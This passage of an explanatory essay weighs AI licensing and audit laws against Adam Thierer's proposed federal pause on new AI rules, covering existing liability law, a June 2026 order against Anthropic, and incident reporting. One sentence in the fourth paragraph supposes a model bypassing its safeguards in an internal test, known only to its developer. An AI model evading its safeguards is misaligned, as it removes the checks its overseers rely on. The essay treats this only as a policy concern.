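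Licensing and starting small are compatible up to a point. A licence that depends on audits needs auditors, test methods and officials who can read the results, and an audit law would help create them. People who want licensing may reasonably answer that developers will keep releasing models in the meantime. The disagreement depends largely on how soon someone expects a model capable of irreversible harm. Expecting one next year is a good reason to accept a crude licensing system now, whereas 15 years would leave time to learn from audits first.

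### Existing law and a pause on new rules

Thierer would instead have Congress block most new AI rules for a "learning period", while officials study which problems need new rules. American lawmakers introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. Thierer fears that conflicting state laws would discourage new products, and doubts that Congress could agree on a single comprehensive law. Congress imposed similar pauses in 1998, when it barred certain taxes on internet access and online commerce, and in 2004 for commercial human spaceflight.

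AI would still be regulated during a pause. Companies would have to obey laws on deceptive practices and civil rights, officials could recall dangerous products, and injured people could sue. Thierer would rather apply these laws to what AI systems do than regulate how powerful they are. This may be enough for many ordinary harms. For example, a court can already hold a lender liable under existing law if it illegally discriminates with an AI system.

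It is less clear what officials would learn during the learning period. A rocket explosion is visible to everyone, but only the developer may know that a model bypassed its safeguards in an internal test. Thierer's pause would at least stop states from regulating the capabilities of frontier models. Depending on its wording, it could also stop them from requiring the disclosures that would show whether existing law was working.

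The June 2026 order against Anthropic, which rested on an export rule, shows the risk of relying on older laws in an emergency. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who describe this kind of "presidential regulation" as less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. A government without a suitable law may use an unsuitable one, which can be worse for companies than a clear new rule.

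Incident reports could help settle how much new law is needed. Bommasani and colleagues expect that existing agencies could deal with some of the reported problems, and that the rest would show where those agencies lack authority. If three years of reports described mostly discrimination, fraud and defective products, Thierer's case would look much stronger, but a series of near misses that no agency had the power to investigate would weaken it.
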